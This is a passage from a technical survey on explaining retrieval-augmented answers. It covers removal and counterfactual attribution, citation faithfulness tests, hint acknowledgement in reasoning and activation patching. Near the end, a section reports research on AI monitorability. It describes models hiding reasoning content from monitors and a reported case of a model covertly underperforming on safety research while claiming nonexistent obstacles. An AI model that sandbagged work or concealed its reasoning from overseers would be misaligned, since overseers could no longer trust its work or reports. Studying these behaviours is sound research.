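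These measures can even give the same score to methods that disagree. In the bridge example, leave-one-out and the Shapley value both rank A and B equally and C last. Both therefore get a perfect linear datamodeling score and the same drop after removing the top two passages, although their scores for A are 0.02 and 0.31. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found similarly small differences between methods on SQuAD, where each question comes with a single paragraph. They removed the top-ranked text step by step and measured the area under the resulting curve for a 770-million-parameter model. C-LIME scored 61.2, and L-SHAP and leave-one-out both scored 59.9.

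Monteiro Paes and colleagues surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners about explanations of summaries. Significantly more of them judged the BERTScore version faithful than the version that used the model's own probabilities. This doesn't settle which version is more faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, such judgements measure only plausibility.

Planted texts are better evidence because the researcher knows what caused the answer. But Wang and colleagues planted false answers, which the model was unlikely to produce from memory. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that existing methods fail when the context overlaps with the model's knowledge, so a low score cannot show that a statement came from memory.

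Liu and colleagues worked with models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues ran some tests on Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini. Most of the other results come from models of 9 billion parameters or fewer.

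## Finding the smallest change that alters the answer

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input and the resulting answer, for example "without passages A and B, the model would have answered 1923". An operator can act on this, perhaps by checking both documents. Removal scores measure how much a passage raised the probability of an answer, but not whether the model would have answered differently without it, or what it would have answered instead.

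Many changes would alter any given answer, and most of them explain very little. Deleting every passage will often do it, for instance. Researchers therefore look for the smallest change. If f(x) is the model's answer to input x, and d(x, x′) is the distance between two inputs, the counterfactual is the input x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

When the change consists of removing passages, the distance can simply be the number removed.

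### Minimal sets in the bridge example

Suppose the model always outputs its most likely answer, and that without A and B it gives "1923" a probability of 0.45 and "1932" a probability of 0.30. Removing any one of the three passages leaves the answer at "1932", and so does removing C together with either A or B. The set {A, B} is therefore minimal, because removing all of it changes the answer and removing only part of it does not.

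Leave-one-out made A and B, the two passages about the bridge, look irrelevant, but their Shapley values show that they mattered. The two texts about Alice's height had similar Shapley values for the opposite reason, which is that the model needed both. Removing either of those texts changes the answer, so each is a minimal set by itself. For the bridge, the only minimal set contains both A and B.

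A question can have several minimal sets. To say when the designer's best-known bridge opened, the model may need passage C to identify the bridge and either A or B for the date. Removing C would change the answer, and so would removing both A and B. {C} and {A, B} are therefore both minimal, and they are equally valid explanations. With ten passages there could in theory be up to 252 minimal sets, and Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* that a long list may overwhelm users.

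Counterfactuals also miss effects that don't change the answer. If no other year had a probability above 0.30, the model would still answer "1932" whichever passages were removed, so there would be no minimal set, even though the passages had tripled that answer's probability.

### How RAGE searches

Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2024), in *RAGE Against the Machine*, built an interactive tool that looks for such sets. Their version used BM25 to retrieve documents and Llama 2 7B Chat to answer. The top-down search works as follows:

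1. The model answers with all the passages in the prompt.
2. RAGE removes one passage at a time and generates a new answer each time. If none of these removals changes the answer, it tries pairs, then sets of three, and so on.
3. Among sets of the same size, it first tries those with the highest total relevance. The user can choose to measure relevance by the retriever's scores or by the attention that the model pays to each passage.
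4. It compares each new answer with the original after converting both to lowercase and stripping punctuation and extra spaces.
5. It stops at the first set that changes the answer, or when it reaches a limit on the number of attempts.

In the bridge example, this takes three single removals and then, if A and B have the highest relevance scores, the removal of one pair. The search needs only the text of the model's answers if the relevance scores come from the retriever, but it needs access to the model's internals if they come from attention.

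RAGE stops at the first success, so it finds one of the smallest sets, not all the minimal ones. For the question about the designer, it would report {C} and never reach {A, B}.

The number of calls also grows quickly with redundancy. If the smallest set among ten passages has two members, the search has to test at most 55 sets. Wang and colleagues planted five interchangeable false passages among 50 texts. A top-down search would have to test all 251,175 sets of one to four texts before it reached sets of five. Ordering the sets by relevance would not avoid these tests, because it only changes the order within each size.

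RAGE can also search from the bottom up. It starts with the answer the model gives without any passages, then looks for the smallest set whose addition produces the target answer. This set is sufficient to produce the answer, whereas a top-down search finds a set whose removal changes it. For the planted texts, a bottom-up search would take at most 50 attempts, since one text is enough. For the bridge, it would find A or B.

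One demonstration shows why both are useful. Ten documents each named the tennis player of the year for a different year from 2010 to 2019, and the model correctly answered that Novak Djokovic had won five times. RAGE cited the five documents for the years he won. If the model counted four wins after one of these documents was removed, a top-down search might have stopped there.

### Rules that hold for every combination

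A counterfactual describes one changed prompt. Rorseth and colleagues (2025) instead search for rules that hold whichever other passages are present. A retention rule identifies passages whose presence always leads to a given kind of answer, and an omission rule identifies passages whose absence always does. In the bridge example, "if A is present, the model answers 1932" is a valid retention rule because it holds with or without B and C. The same rule holds for B. A valid omission rule is that the model never answers "1932" if A and B are both absent.

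Checking every combination of n passages takes 2^n model calls, but the search can skip many of them. It starts with all the passages and works down to smaller sets. If the answer is wrong for the set {A, C}, for example, no retention rule can hold for A alone or C alone, because {A, C} would be an exception to both. The search can then drop {A} and {C} without running the model on them.

They tested this on 50 HotpotQA questions with GPT-5 mini, giving it up to ten documents, two of which it needed to answer. Ten documents have 1,024 possible sets, and the search used about 500 calls to find all the retention rules and about 250 to find all the omission rules. The model sometimes guessed the right answer without the necessary documents, so fewer omission rules held than expected. Parametric memory causes the same problem for the bridge, where the passages may be sufficient for the answer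 but not necessary.

For longer lists, they suggest grouping documents, discarding the groups that no rule mentions, and splitting the rest. In their case with 50 documents containing malicious instructions, this procedure needed at most 78 calls to find two that bypassed a safeguard only when both were present.

### Changing the order or the wording

Removing a passage takes information out of the prompt. Another kind of edit is to reorder the passages, which keeps all the information. If the answer changes after reordering, the position of the passages must have affected it.

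To find the smallest reordering that changes the answer, RAGE ranks every possible order by its similarity to the original, using Kendall's tau:

τ = 1 − 4D / (k(k − 1))

where k is the number of passages and D is the number of pairs whose relative order has reversed. With three passages, swapping two neighbours gives 0.33 and reversing the whole list gives −1. RAGE tests the most similar orders first. It generates all k! orders before sorting them, which is easy for five passages (120 orders) but not for ten (3.6 million). Users who only want an overview can test a random sample.

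In another demonstration, the model had to choose the best of three tennis players from documents that ranked them by different statistics. It answered "Roger Federer", and every combination of documents that led to this answer included the first document, which ranked players by match wins. Moving that document from first place to second changed the answer to "Novak Djokovic". The document's position therefore mattered as well as its content, which a test that only removed documents would not have shown. In a third example, the model named the previous year's US Open champion whenever the most recent document moved towards the middle of the list. These are single examples with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, so they show that document order can affect answers, but not how often it does.

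*RAG-Ex*, a framework by Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues (2024), splits the prompt into units such as sentences, edits one unit at a time and generates a new answer from each edited prompt. The less similar the new answer is to the original, the more weight the edited unit receives.

The code repository for *RAG-Ex* lists six kinds of edit: leaving a unit out, inserting random words around it, replacing named entities with random words, reordering the sentence, and swapping words for antonyms or synonyms. A synonym should leave the answer alone, so a change suggests that the model is sensitive to the wording. An antonym should often change the answer, so if nothing happens, the model may have ignored the sentence or had another source. (Replacing a value such as a date is a special case of rewording, which researchers mainly use to separate passages from memory.)

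| Edit | What a changed answer suggests | Number of possible edits | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing passages | The model needed something in them | 2^n − 1 | The remaining passages also change position |
| Reordering passages | Position affected the answer | n! − 1 | One passage may refer to another |
| Rewording a passage | Its wording or meaning affected the answer | No fixed limit | A synonym may alter the meaning |

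RAG-Ex edits one unit at a time, so, like leave-one-out, it can miss the influence of passages that repeat each other. Its results also depend on how it compares answers, for which the repository offers four measures, including edit distance and the similarity of sentence vectors. The edit distance between "1932" and "The bridge opened in 1932" is large, although the answer is the same, while the vectors of two sentences with different years may be nearly identical. Rorseth and colleagues avoided some of these problems in their work on rules by having a language model judge whether two answers with different wording meant the same thing.

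Another remedy is to make the answers shorter. *XGRAG* (2026), which explains answers drawn from knowledge graphs, uses a stricter prompt that tells the model to be concise and to rely only on the context. Shorter answers make the effect of an edit easier to see, but the explanation applies to the system with the new prompt, which may rely less on its memory than the original did.

*Towards End-to-End Model-Agnostic Explanations for RAG Systems* (Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) reports that simply leaving units out gave the most intuitive explanations. The units the method highlighted matched those users had marked as important with an F1 score of 76.9%. Both results concern plausibility, not faithfulness.

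### Telling a real effect from noise

If a model samples its answers, a new answer may differ from the original even when the edit had no effect. Suppose an investigator samples one answer after each single removal in the bridge example. The model would give an answer other than "1932" 10% of the time without A, 10% without B and 8% without C. At least one removal would therefore appear to flip the answer in about 25% of searches (1 − 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.92), and RAGE's procedure would stop too early and attribute the answer to a single passage. If the search did reach the removal of both A and B, the model would still answer "1932" 30% of the time.

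The solution is to generate several answers for each prompt and compare rates. About a dozen answers per prompt would usually show the effect of removing both A and B. It is also sensible to retest the selected set with fresh answers, because a search that tries many sets will find some that flip the answer by chance.

In *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?*, Vohra, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took 64 questions from HybridQA, a dataset whose questions combine tables with linked Wikipedia passages. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had correctly selected the linked page for each question. The researchers generated three answers to each question with the full prompt and three without the linked passage. As a control, they also generated three answers to 59 of the questions after removing a different passage of similar length that did not contain the answer.

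Removing the linked passage lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 77.6 percentage points. Because any removal shortens the prompt and moves the remaining passages, 59 of the questions had a control that removed the other passage instead. On those questions, accuracy was 96.0% after removing the other passage and 14.7% after removing the linked one. The size of the drop is not typical, since Vohra and colleagues chose cases in which earlier answers had been right with the passage and wrong without it.

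Always taking the most likely token avoids most sampling noise, although this isn't possible with some models. Near-ties remain a problem. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was about to write "complete" (probability 14.4%). Deleting "and" from the earlier text lowered this to 8.5%, and the model chose "significant" (12.1%) instead. This tiny edit changed the output, but mainly because the two words were almost tied. Reporting the probabilities or rates before and after the edit makes such cases easy to recognise.

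### Asking the model for the counterfactual

Searching for the smallest change takes many model calls. A quicker option is to ask the model which edit would have changed its answer. The suggested edit is useful only if it is valid, meaning that it flips the answer, and minimal, meaning that no smaller edit would.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. Each model answered a question, revised the question so that its answer would become a given target, and then answered the revised question. The edit was valid if this second answer matched the target. When the models answered the revised questions in a fresh context, 42% to 99% of their edits to movie reviews were valid, depending on the model, but only 0% to 13% of their edits to arithmetic problems were.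 In one case, a Llama model had to change a problem so that the answer became 25. The correct answer to its revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26.

For the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, validity on the arithmetic problems was 0% in a fresh context and 86% when the original answer and the request were still included. The earlier exchange showed which answer the model was supposed to reach, so this kind of check needs a new conversation.

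Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, also measured minimality. This is hard to do with ordinary text because nobody can check every smaller edit, so they used simple tables and asked models to predict income, house prices or heart disease from two to four features. Each dataset contained every combination of feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936 of them. They collected the model's prediction for each combination, then found the closest input with a different prediction.

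They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range and averaging over the features. A valid edit's excess distance is its distance from the original minus the distance from the original to the closest input that flips the prediction. An excess distance of zero means the edit is minimal. The table shows results for the house price task, in which models predicted whether a house cost more than $1.5 million.

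| Model | Valid edits, no limit on size | Excess distance | Valid edits, asked for the smallest | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.41 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 99.9% | 0.37 | 18% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.38 | 19% | 0.05 |
| o3 | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |

When the prompt didn't ask for the smallest edit, the models made changes so large that they were certain to flip the prediction. To move a house above the threshold, o3 set every feature to its maximum in 46% of cases. When the prompt did ask for the smallest edit, most edits were too small to flip the prediction. Across all seven models and three datasets, 2.9% of edits were exactly minimal without the request and 14.9% with it.

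Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the models' failures. They reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its invalid edits failed under every version, so an unstable decision boundary was not the main cause. Reasoning models could calculate the distances almost perfectly. However, in 30 reasoning traces from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the researchers found no attempt to predict what the model itself would answer. Telling the model to make that prediction raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

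A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), compared ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on movie reviews and on judging whether one sentence implies another. Larger models did much better, with validity on movie reviews rising from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link with general ability, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured only how close edits were to the original text, not whether a smaller edit would have worked.

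Kalyvas and colleagues also had models list the words behind their prediction before editing those words. The edits usually became smaller and overlapped more with the evidence people had marked, which made the explanations look better. But the edits flipped the prediction less reliably, so the explanations described the model less accurately.

Models also make mistakes on the simpler question of whether a given removal matters. Jiang and colleagues measured how much deleting each word of a prompt changed the probability of the model's response, then asked the same model whether the response depended on that word. Across four Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3 models and three datasets, the models answered "no" for 9.1% to 68.0% of the words that had a substantial effect. In a related test of single-word predictions, human annotators agreed with 87% of one model's "no" answers. The models may be judging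 whether a word should matter, as a person would, rather than whether it did.

None of these experiments asked a model which retrieved passages its answer depended on. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues left search and retrieval for future work because open-ended answers are difficult to judge automatically. For short factual answers, however, the test is easy to run on a RAG system. Three passages allow only seven possible removals, so an investigator can find every minimal set and check the model's reply exactly. For the bridge question, a reply naming only A would be invalid, one naming all three passages would be valid but not minimal, and only {A, B} would be both valid and minimal.

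## Asking the model for its reasons and its citations

Most RAG systems already prompt the model to explain its answers by citing the passages it used. An operator can also ask for a rationale, in which the model gives reasons in its own words. Both require little more than some extra tokens, while removal tests can take hundreds of extra runs. But citations and rationales are also text generated by the model, which can write "[A]" without having used passage A.

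### Reasons written before, with and after the answer

What a rationale can reveal about cause depends partly on when the model produces it. The strictest arrangement selects the evidence first and withholds everything else. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together to do this. One network reads the whole text and selects some of the words, and the other makes a prediction from those words alone. Training minimises

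‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σ_t |z_t − z_{t−1}|

where x is the text, z marks each word as selected (1) or not (0), enc(z, x) is the prediction from the selected words and y is the correct output. The first term favours selections that are enough for an accurate prediction, the second penalises long selections, and the third penalises scattered ones.

Lei and colleagues trained the networks without examples of which words people would have chosen. They tested the method on beer reviews that rate appearance, smell and other qualities separately. For appearance, 96% of the words it selected came from sentences that annotators had marked as describing appearance, compared with 81% when words were selected by attention weights.

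Suppose a RAG system worked this way and passed only A's sentence about the opening to a second model. Passage B could then affect the year in the answer only by influencing which sentence was selected. This wouldn't explain why the system selected A's sentence over B's, and the year might still come from the second model's training. The arrangement also works only if the system withholds the rest of the retrieved text from the model that answers. If a prompt asks a model to quote its evidence and then answer in the same response, all three passages are still in the input when the model writes the year.

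Step-by-step reasoning, often called chain of thought, also comes before the answer, so the model can use it when answering. But the model can still use the question and the passages too, and it may get "1932" directly from them, whatever the reasoning contains.

A citation written with the answer can affect only the text that follows it. After "1932 [A]", a model may be more likely to take the next fact from A as well. In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to strengthen this effect. They argue that ordinary models treat citation markers as generic placeholders, which leads to wrong or non-existent citations. Their method gives each marker the average vector of the words in its document and trains the model to attend more to earlier markers as it continues writing.

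Justifications and citations generated after an answer cannot have caused it, but they can still be accurate. If a user asks why the model answered 1932 and its output cites reliance on passages A and B, removing both passages may well confirm this.

| Form of rationale | Can it affect the answer? | What else can affect the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence selected first, with the rest withheld | Yes | The answering model's memory |
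| Step-by-step reasoning | Yes | The passages directly, and memory |
| Citation written with the answer | Only the text after it | The passages and memory |
| Justification or citation added later | No | The passages, if the model had them, and memory |

### Checking that a passage supports a statement

Yu and colleagues tested their method on ALCE, a benchmark for cited answers that uses an entailment model called TRUE. The basic procedure is as follows:

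1. Split the answer into statements and pair each one with the passages it cites.
2. Give the entailment model the cited text and the statement, and ask whether the text implies the statement.
3. Average the results. Citation precision is the share of citations that are correct, and citation recall is the share of all statements that have a correct citation.

The first step is difficult when the cited statement is very short. No passage can imply "1932" by itself, so the evaluator has to use the question to expand it into "The bridge opened in 1932". Wallat and colleagues point out that many cited statements are only a word or two long, and that the underlying claim may be unclear.

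They also give an example of how averages can mislead. A user asks how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The model answers that in the novel *The Choice*, Gabby is in a coma for three months. It attaches two citations to "novel" and three to the title, but none to "three months". If the cited documents discuss that novel, citation precision could be 100%, although the only fact the user asked for has no citation.

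Of the four questions that "why" can cover, the entailment check answers only whether the passage supports the statement. (Whether entailment scores also help to predict provenance is something researchers can test on answers whose source they know.)

### Planting phrases in other documents

Wallat and colleagues tested whether citations are faithful as well as correct. They reasoned that adding irrelevant material to the prompt should not change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same. They ran Command R+, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on a 1,444-question version of Natural Questions, a dataset of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia.

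The model first answered each question with citations. The researchers then took a cited statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a different document. They put the altered document in the prompt, had the model answer the question again, and counted how often it cited that document for the same statement.

They tried this with three kinds of document. They added random documents to the prompt, and replaced original documents with altered versions of the other two kinds.

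| Document that received the phrase | Questions | Altered document cited |
|---|---|---|
| Random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| Document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The model repeated the old statement in 63% to 70% of the new answers. The 12% figure is 116 out of 936 cases. Since 936 is 70% of 1,344, the percentages seem to cover only the answers that repeated the statement.

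An equivalent test for the bridge would add "1932" to the end of passage C, which is about the designer. If the model then answered "1932 [C]", it would be citing a passage that contains the right number but no information about when the bridge opened. Wallat and colleagues regard such citations as a sign of post-rationalisation, and so of an answer from memory.

### Why a misplaced citation doesn't prove the answer came from memory

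The experiment is good evidence that Command R+ often chose citations by shallow matching, but much weaker evidence about where the answers came from. In the bridge test, passages A and B would still be in the prompt, so the model could read the year in A, write it, and then cite C because C also contains "1932". The citation would be wrong, but the answer would have come from a retrieved passage. The model could also have recalled the year from its training, and the output would be the same.

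The planted phrase may also have influenced the second answer. An extra "1932" in the prompt gives the model another place to copy the year from. Command R+ also selects its citations before it writes its answer, so the phrase could have affected that selection. In that case passage C helped cause the statement, and the citation is unfaithful only because C doesn't support it. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the inserted text doesn't change how the model produces its answer, and that checking this would require looking at the model's internal states. Van Dort and Heuss later examined how citing works inside the model.

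Another problem is that the paper's abstract treats 57% as the share of citations that are post-rationalised, when the experiment measured how often a planted phrase attracted a citation. A model might rely on A and cite it faithfully, then be misled by a decoy in the second run and be counted as post-rationalising. A different model might answer from memory, cite A because it agrees with the answer, and keep citing A whatever anyone adds to C, so it would not be counted.

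Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control in which they planted nothing. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and required exactly one citation per sentence. From each cited sentence they took the four consecutive words with the most characters and appended them to another passage. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

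After words were planted in retrieved passages that the model hadn't cited, it cited the altered passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions (52 of 371), 14.8% and 9.1% on two other datasets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on one based on web pages. The whole effect is due to the planted words. The model always chose its most likely token, so removing those words would produce the original answer again, which didn't cite that passage for that claim. The control rate is therefore zero, and no new runs were needed to establish it.

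These rates are far below 57%, but the models and the counting rules both differed. A case counted for Command R+ even if it cited the altered document in addition to the original one, but counted for Qwen only if it gave up its original citation. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every claim, whether or not the planted words reappeared in the new answer. They found that the words came back in 60% to 74% of answers even when nothing was planted, because the model repeated itself.

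Khan and Bhuyan's control raises a doubt about results for documents the model already cited for something else. If a researcher counts a citation anywhere in the new answer, the control rate is 100%, because the model was already citing the document. Planting the phrase lowered the rate to between 79% and 90%. This doesn't clearly undermine Wallat and colleagues' figure of 55%, because they describe counting citations for the statement they had planted. When Khan and Bhuyan counted that way, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

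They also tested three search agents trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. With the same five passages in the prompt, the agents cited the altered passage for 12.8% to 14.7% of claims on Natural Questions, about the same as the original model. The study could reliably detect differences of about 7 percentage points or more, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

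Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one in seven citations on the Wikipedia datasets is unfaithful. The same objection applies, because that figure is how often citations moved after someone planted a decoy. The supporting passage also stayed in the prompt, so their result doesn't show that the model answered from memory either. To test that, a researcher would have to change or remove the evidence for the answer.

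### Whether reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Researchers have tested written reasoning in a similar way. They add a hint to a question, select the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. The acknowledgement rate is

(answers changed by the hint whose reasoning mentions it) / (all answers changed by the hint)

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, for example by arranging the example questions so that the positions of the correct answers followed a pattern, or by attributing an answer to an authority. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that these features regularly changed the models' answers and that the written reasoning didn't mention them.

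In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

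Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters (one developer did not disclose its model's size). Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third gave it in a tag labelled as the answer key. A language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A separate keyword search covered both the reasoning and the final answer shown to the user. The table shows five of the models.

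| Model | Reasoning acknowledges hint (judge) | Keywords in reasoning | Keywords in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Across all 12 models, the share of hints that the judge found a model had acknowledged ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with little relation to model size. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that offered an answer obtained through unauthorised access, but only 35.5% of those about an earlier conversation.

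DeepSeek-R1's rate of 74.8% is nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that the new judge accepted more responses as acknowledgements. The scoring method clearly affects the measured rate. On the same 10,276 changed answers, the judge found acknowledgement in 69.7%, while a procedure that searched for key phrases first and sent only the unclear cases to other judges found it in 82.6%. For the professor hint, the two figures were 53.9% and 97.3%. A phrase search can't distinguish reasoning that relies on the professor's opinion from reasoning that only mentions the professor.

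Young also treated a single switch to the hinted answer as proof of influence, so some switches may have happened by chance. Chance probably explains few of them, because one of the six hints only moved the target answer to the first position, and it produced just 186 switches in 5,976 runs. Among the other hints, chance would matter most for the one about an earlier conversation, which produced only 650 switches.

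The gap between reasoning and final answers matters especially for RAG because many users see only the final answer. Young interprets the gap as the models suppressing what they had recognised. That may be too strong, because the prompt asked for one answer option and didn't ask what had influenced the choice. A RAG prompt that asks for citations might produce answers that mention more of these influences. Researchers could easily adapt the test to RAG by planting a passage that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning and the citations mention it.

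### Incomplete and unfaithful reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling reasoning unfaithful just because it doesn't mention a hint. A short text can't list everything that affected an answer, so the reasoning may be accurate but incomplete. They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and at least 80% of the reasoning in the relevant cases counted as unfaithful by the usual measure.

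To check whether this reasoning had affected the answer, they replaced the reasoning with three dots in one test. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one, so the reasoning had sometimes mattered even though it never mentioned the hint.

Another test separated two routes by which a hint can act. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given question x and reasoning c. Let x_h be the question with the hint, and c_h the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing it. Averaged over questions, the effects are

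direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The researcher measures the direct effect by adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning, and the indirect effect by removing the hint but keeping the reasoning it led to.

Suppose someone claims, in a note added to the bridge prompt, that an engineer believes the answer is 1923. With the original prompt and reasoning, the probability of "1923" is 0.05. Adding the note but keeping the original reasoning raises it to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.20. Leaving the note out but using the reasoning the model wrote with the note present raises it to 0.55, an indirect effect of 0.50. The note therefore affects the answer more through the reasoning than directly, even if the engineer never appears in the reasoning.

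When Zaman and Srivastava used only reasoning that didn't mention the hint, they found that the professor hint had an indirect effect in all three models on all three datasets. The direct effect was usually larger when a tag in the prompt gave the answer outright. They also found indirect effects in some tests of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

This is a good argument against assuming that such reasoning has no effect on the answer. But reasoning can help cause an answer and still leave out where the answer came from. In this case it leaves out the engineer's note, which a reader would need to check to understand why the model answered "1923".

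When Zaman and Srivastava sampled the reasoning 16 times per case, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model mentioned the professor at least once in about 90% of cases, which they interpret as a sign of incompleteness. But taking more samples raises this rate whenever the chance of a mention is above zero. If each sample had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 89% of the time. Their better evidence is that the rates for the other two kinds of hint barely rose with more samples, so these small models almost never mentioned them. Users normally read one response, so the rate for a single sample is the relevant one for them.

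The model that judged whether the reasoning mentioned a hint was also inaccurate, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, so the figure of 80% is uncertain. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they repeated the three-dots test, and a test that makes a model unlearn individual reasoning steps, using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

### Newer models can leave more unwritten

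As part of its testing of frontier models before release, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines whether another system could catch a model misbehaving by reading its actions and reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The underlying study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some were weakening faster than expected.

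According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved difficult maths problems without writing out any working. These problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way.

Combining two retrieved facts is much easier than that. A model of this kind could probably use passage C to identify the designer's best-known bridge, and passage A to find its date, without writing down either step. So reasoning that doesn't mention C is poor evidence that the model didn't use C.

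Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though this was hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's own tests showed a similar improvement. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to modify its reasoning in 60.9% of cases where the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in only 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. These results are for models given explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures for how often models omit things in ordinary use.

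One case from OpenAI involved no such instruction. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the company's researchers, who noticed the model abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles when it worked on safety research. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. The researchers then gave it matched coding tasks, described in the prompt either as safety research or as capabilities work. It completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities work. Showing the effect required comparing two versions of the input, as it does with a removed passage.

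## Locating the internal components behind an answer

Comparing two versions of a prompt can show that a passage changed the output, but not which parts of the model carried the effect. Activation patching can help locate those parts by copying activations between the model's runs on the two prompts.

### How activation patching works

Suppose the bridge prompt contains only passage A, and a researcher makes a second version in which A gives the year as 1923. Nothing else differs. Researchers call the original the clean prompt and the altered version the corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure that works as follows here:

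1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the output of one component, such as an attention head, with the value saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean answer, and repeat for the next component.

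The usual measure is a logit difference, which here is the logit of "1932" minus the logit of "1923". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the recovered part by the whole effect of the corruption:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, which means that patching the head restored half of the effect. A score of 0 means that patching made no difference, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the clean logit difference.

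Logits suit this purpose better than probabilities because components add to them almost directly. But a logit difference can be misleading, because it rises whether "1932" becomes more likely or "1923" becomes less likely. A patch that damaged the model until it had no preference between the two years would give a difference of 0 and a score of 0.33, so checking the two logits separately is sensible.

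Patching can find only components that behave differently on the two prompts, so its results depend on how the prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds components that deal with the language. In the bridge example, changing the year in A shows how the model carries the year forward. Replacing A with a passage about another bridge would also show how the model judges relevance.

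Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing each one separately takes 1,024 runs for every pair of prompts. A common shortcut estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each activation's change between the two runs by the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activation. Researchers often use these estimates to choose candidate heads, then patch those heads to measure their actual effects.

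### Restoring an effect and breaking it

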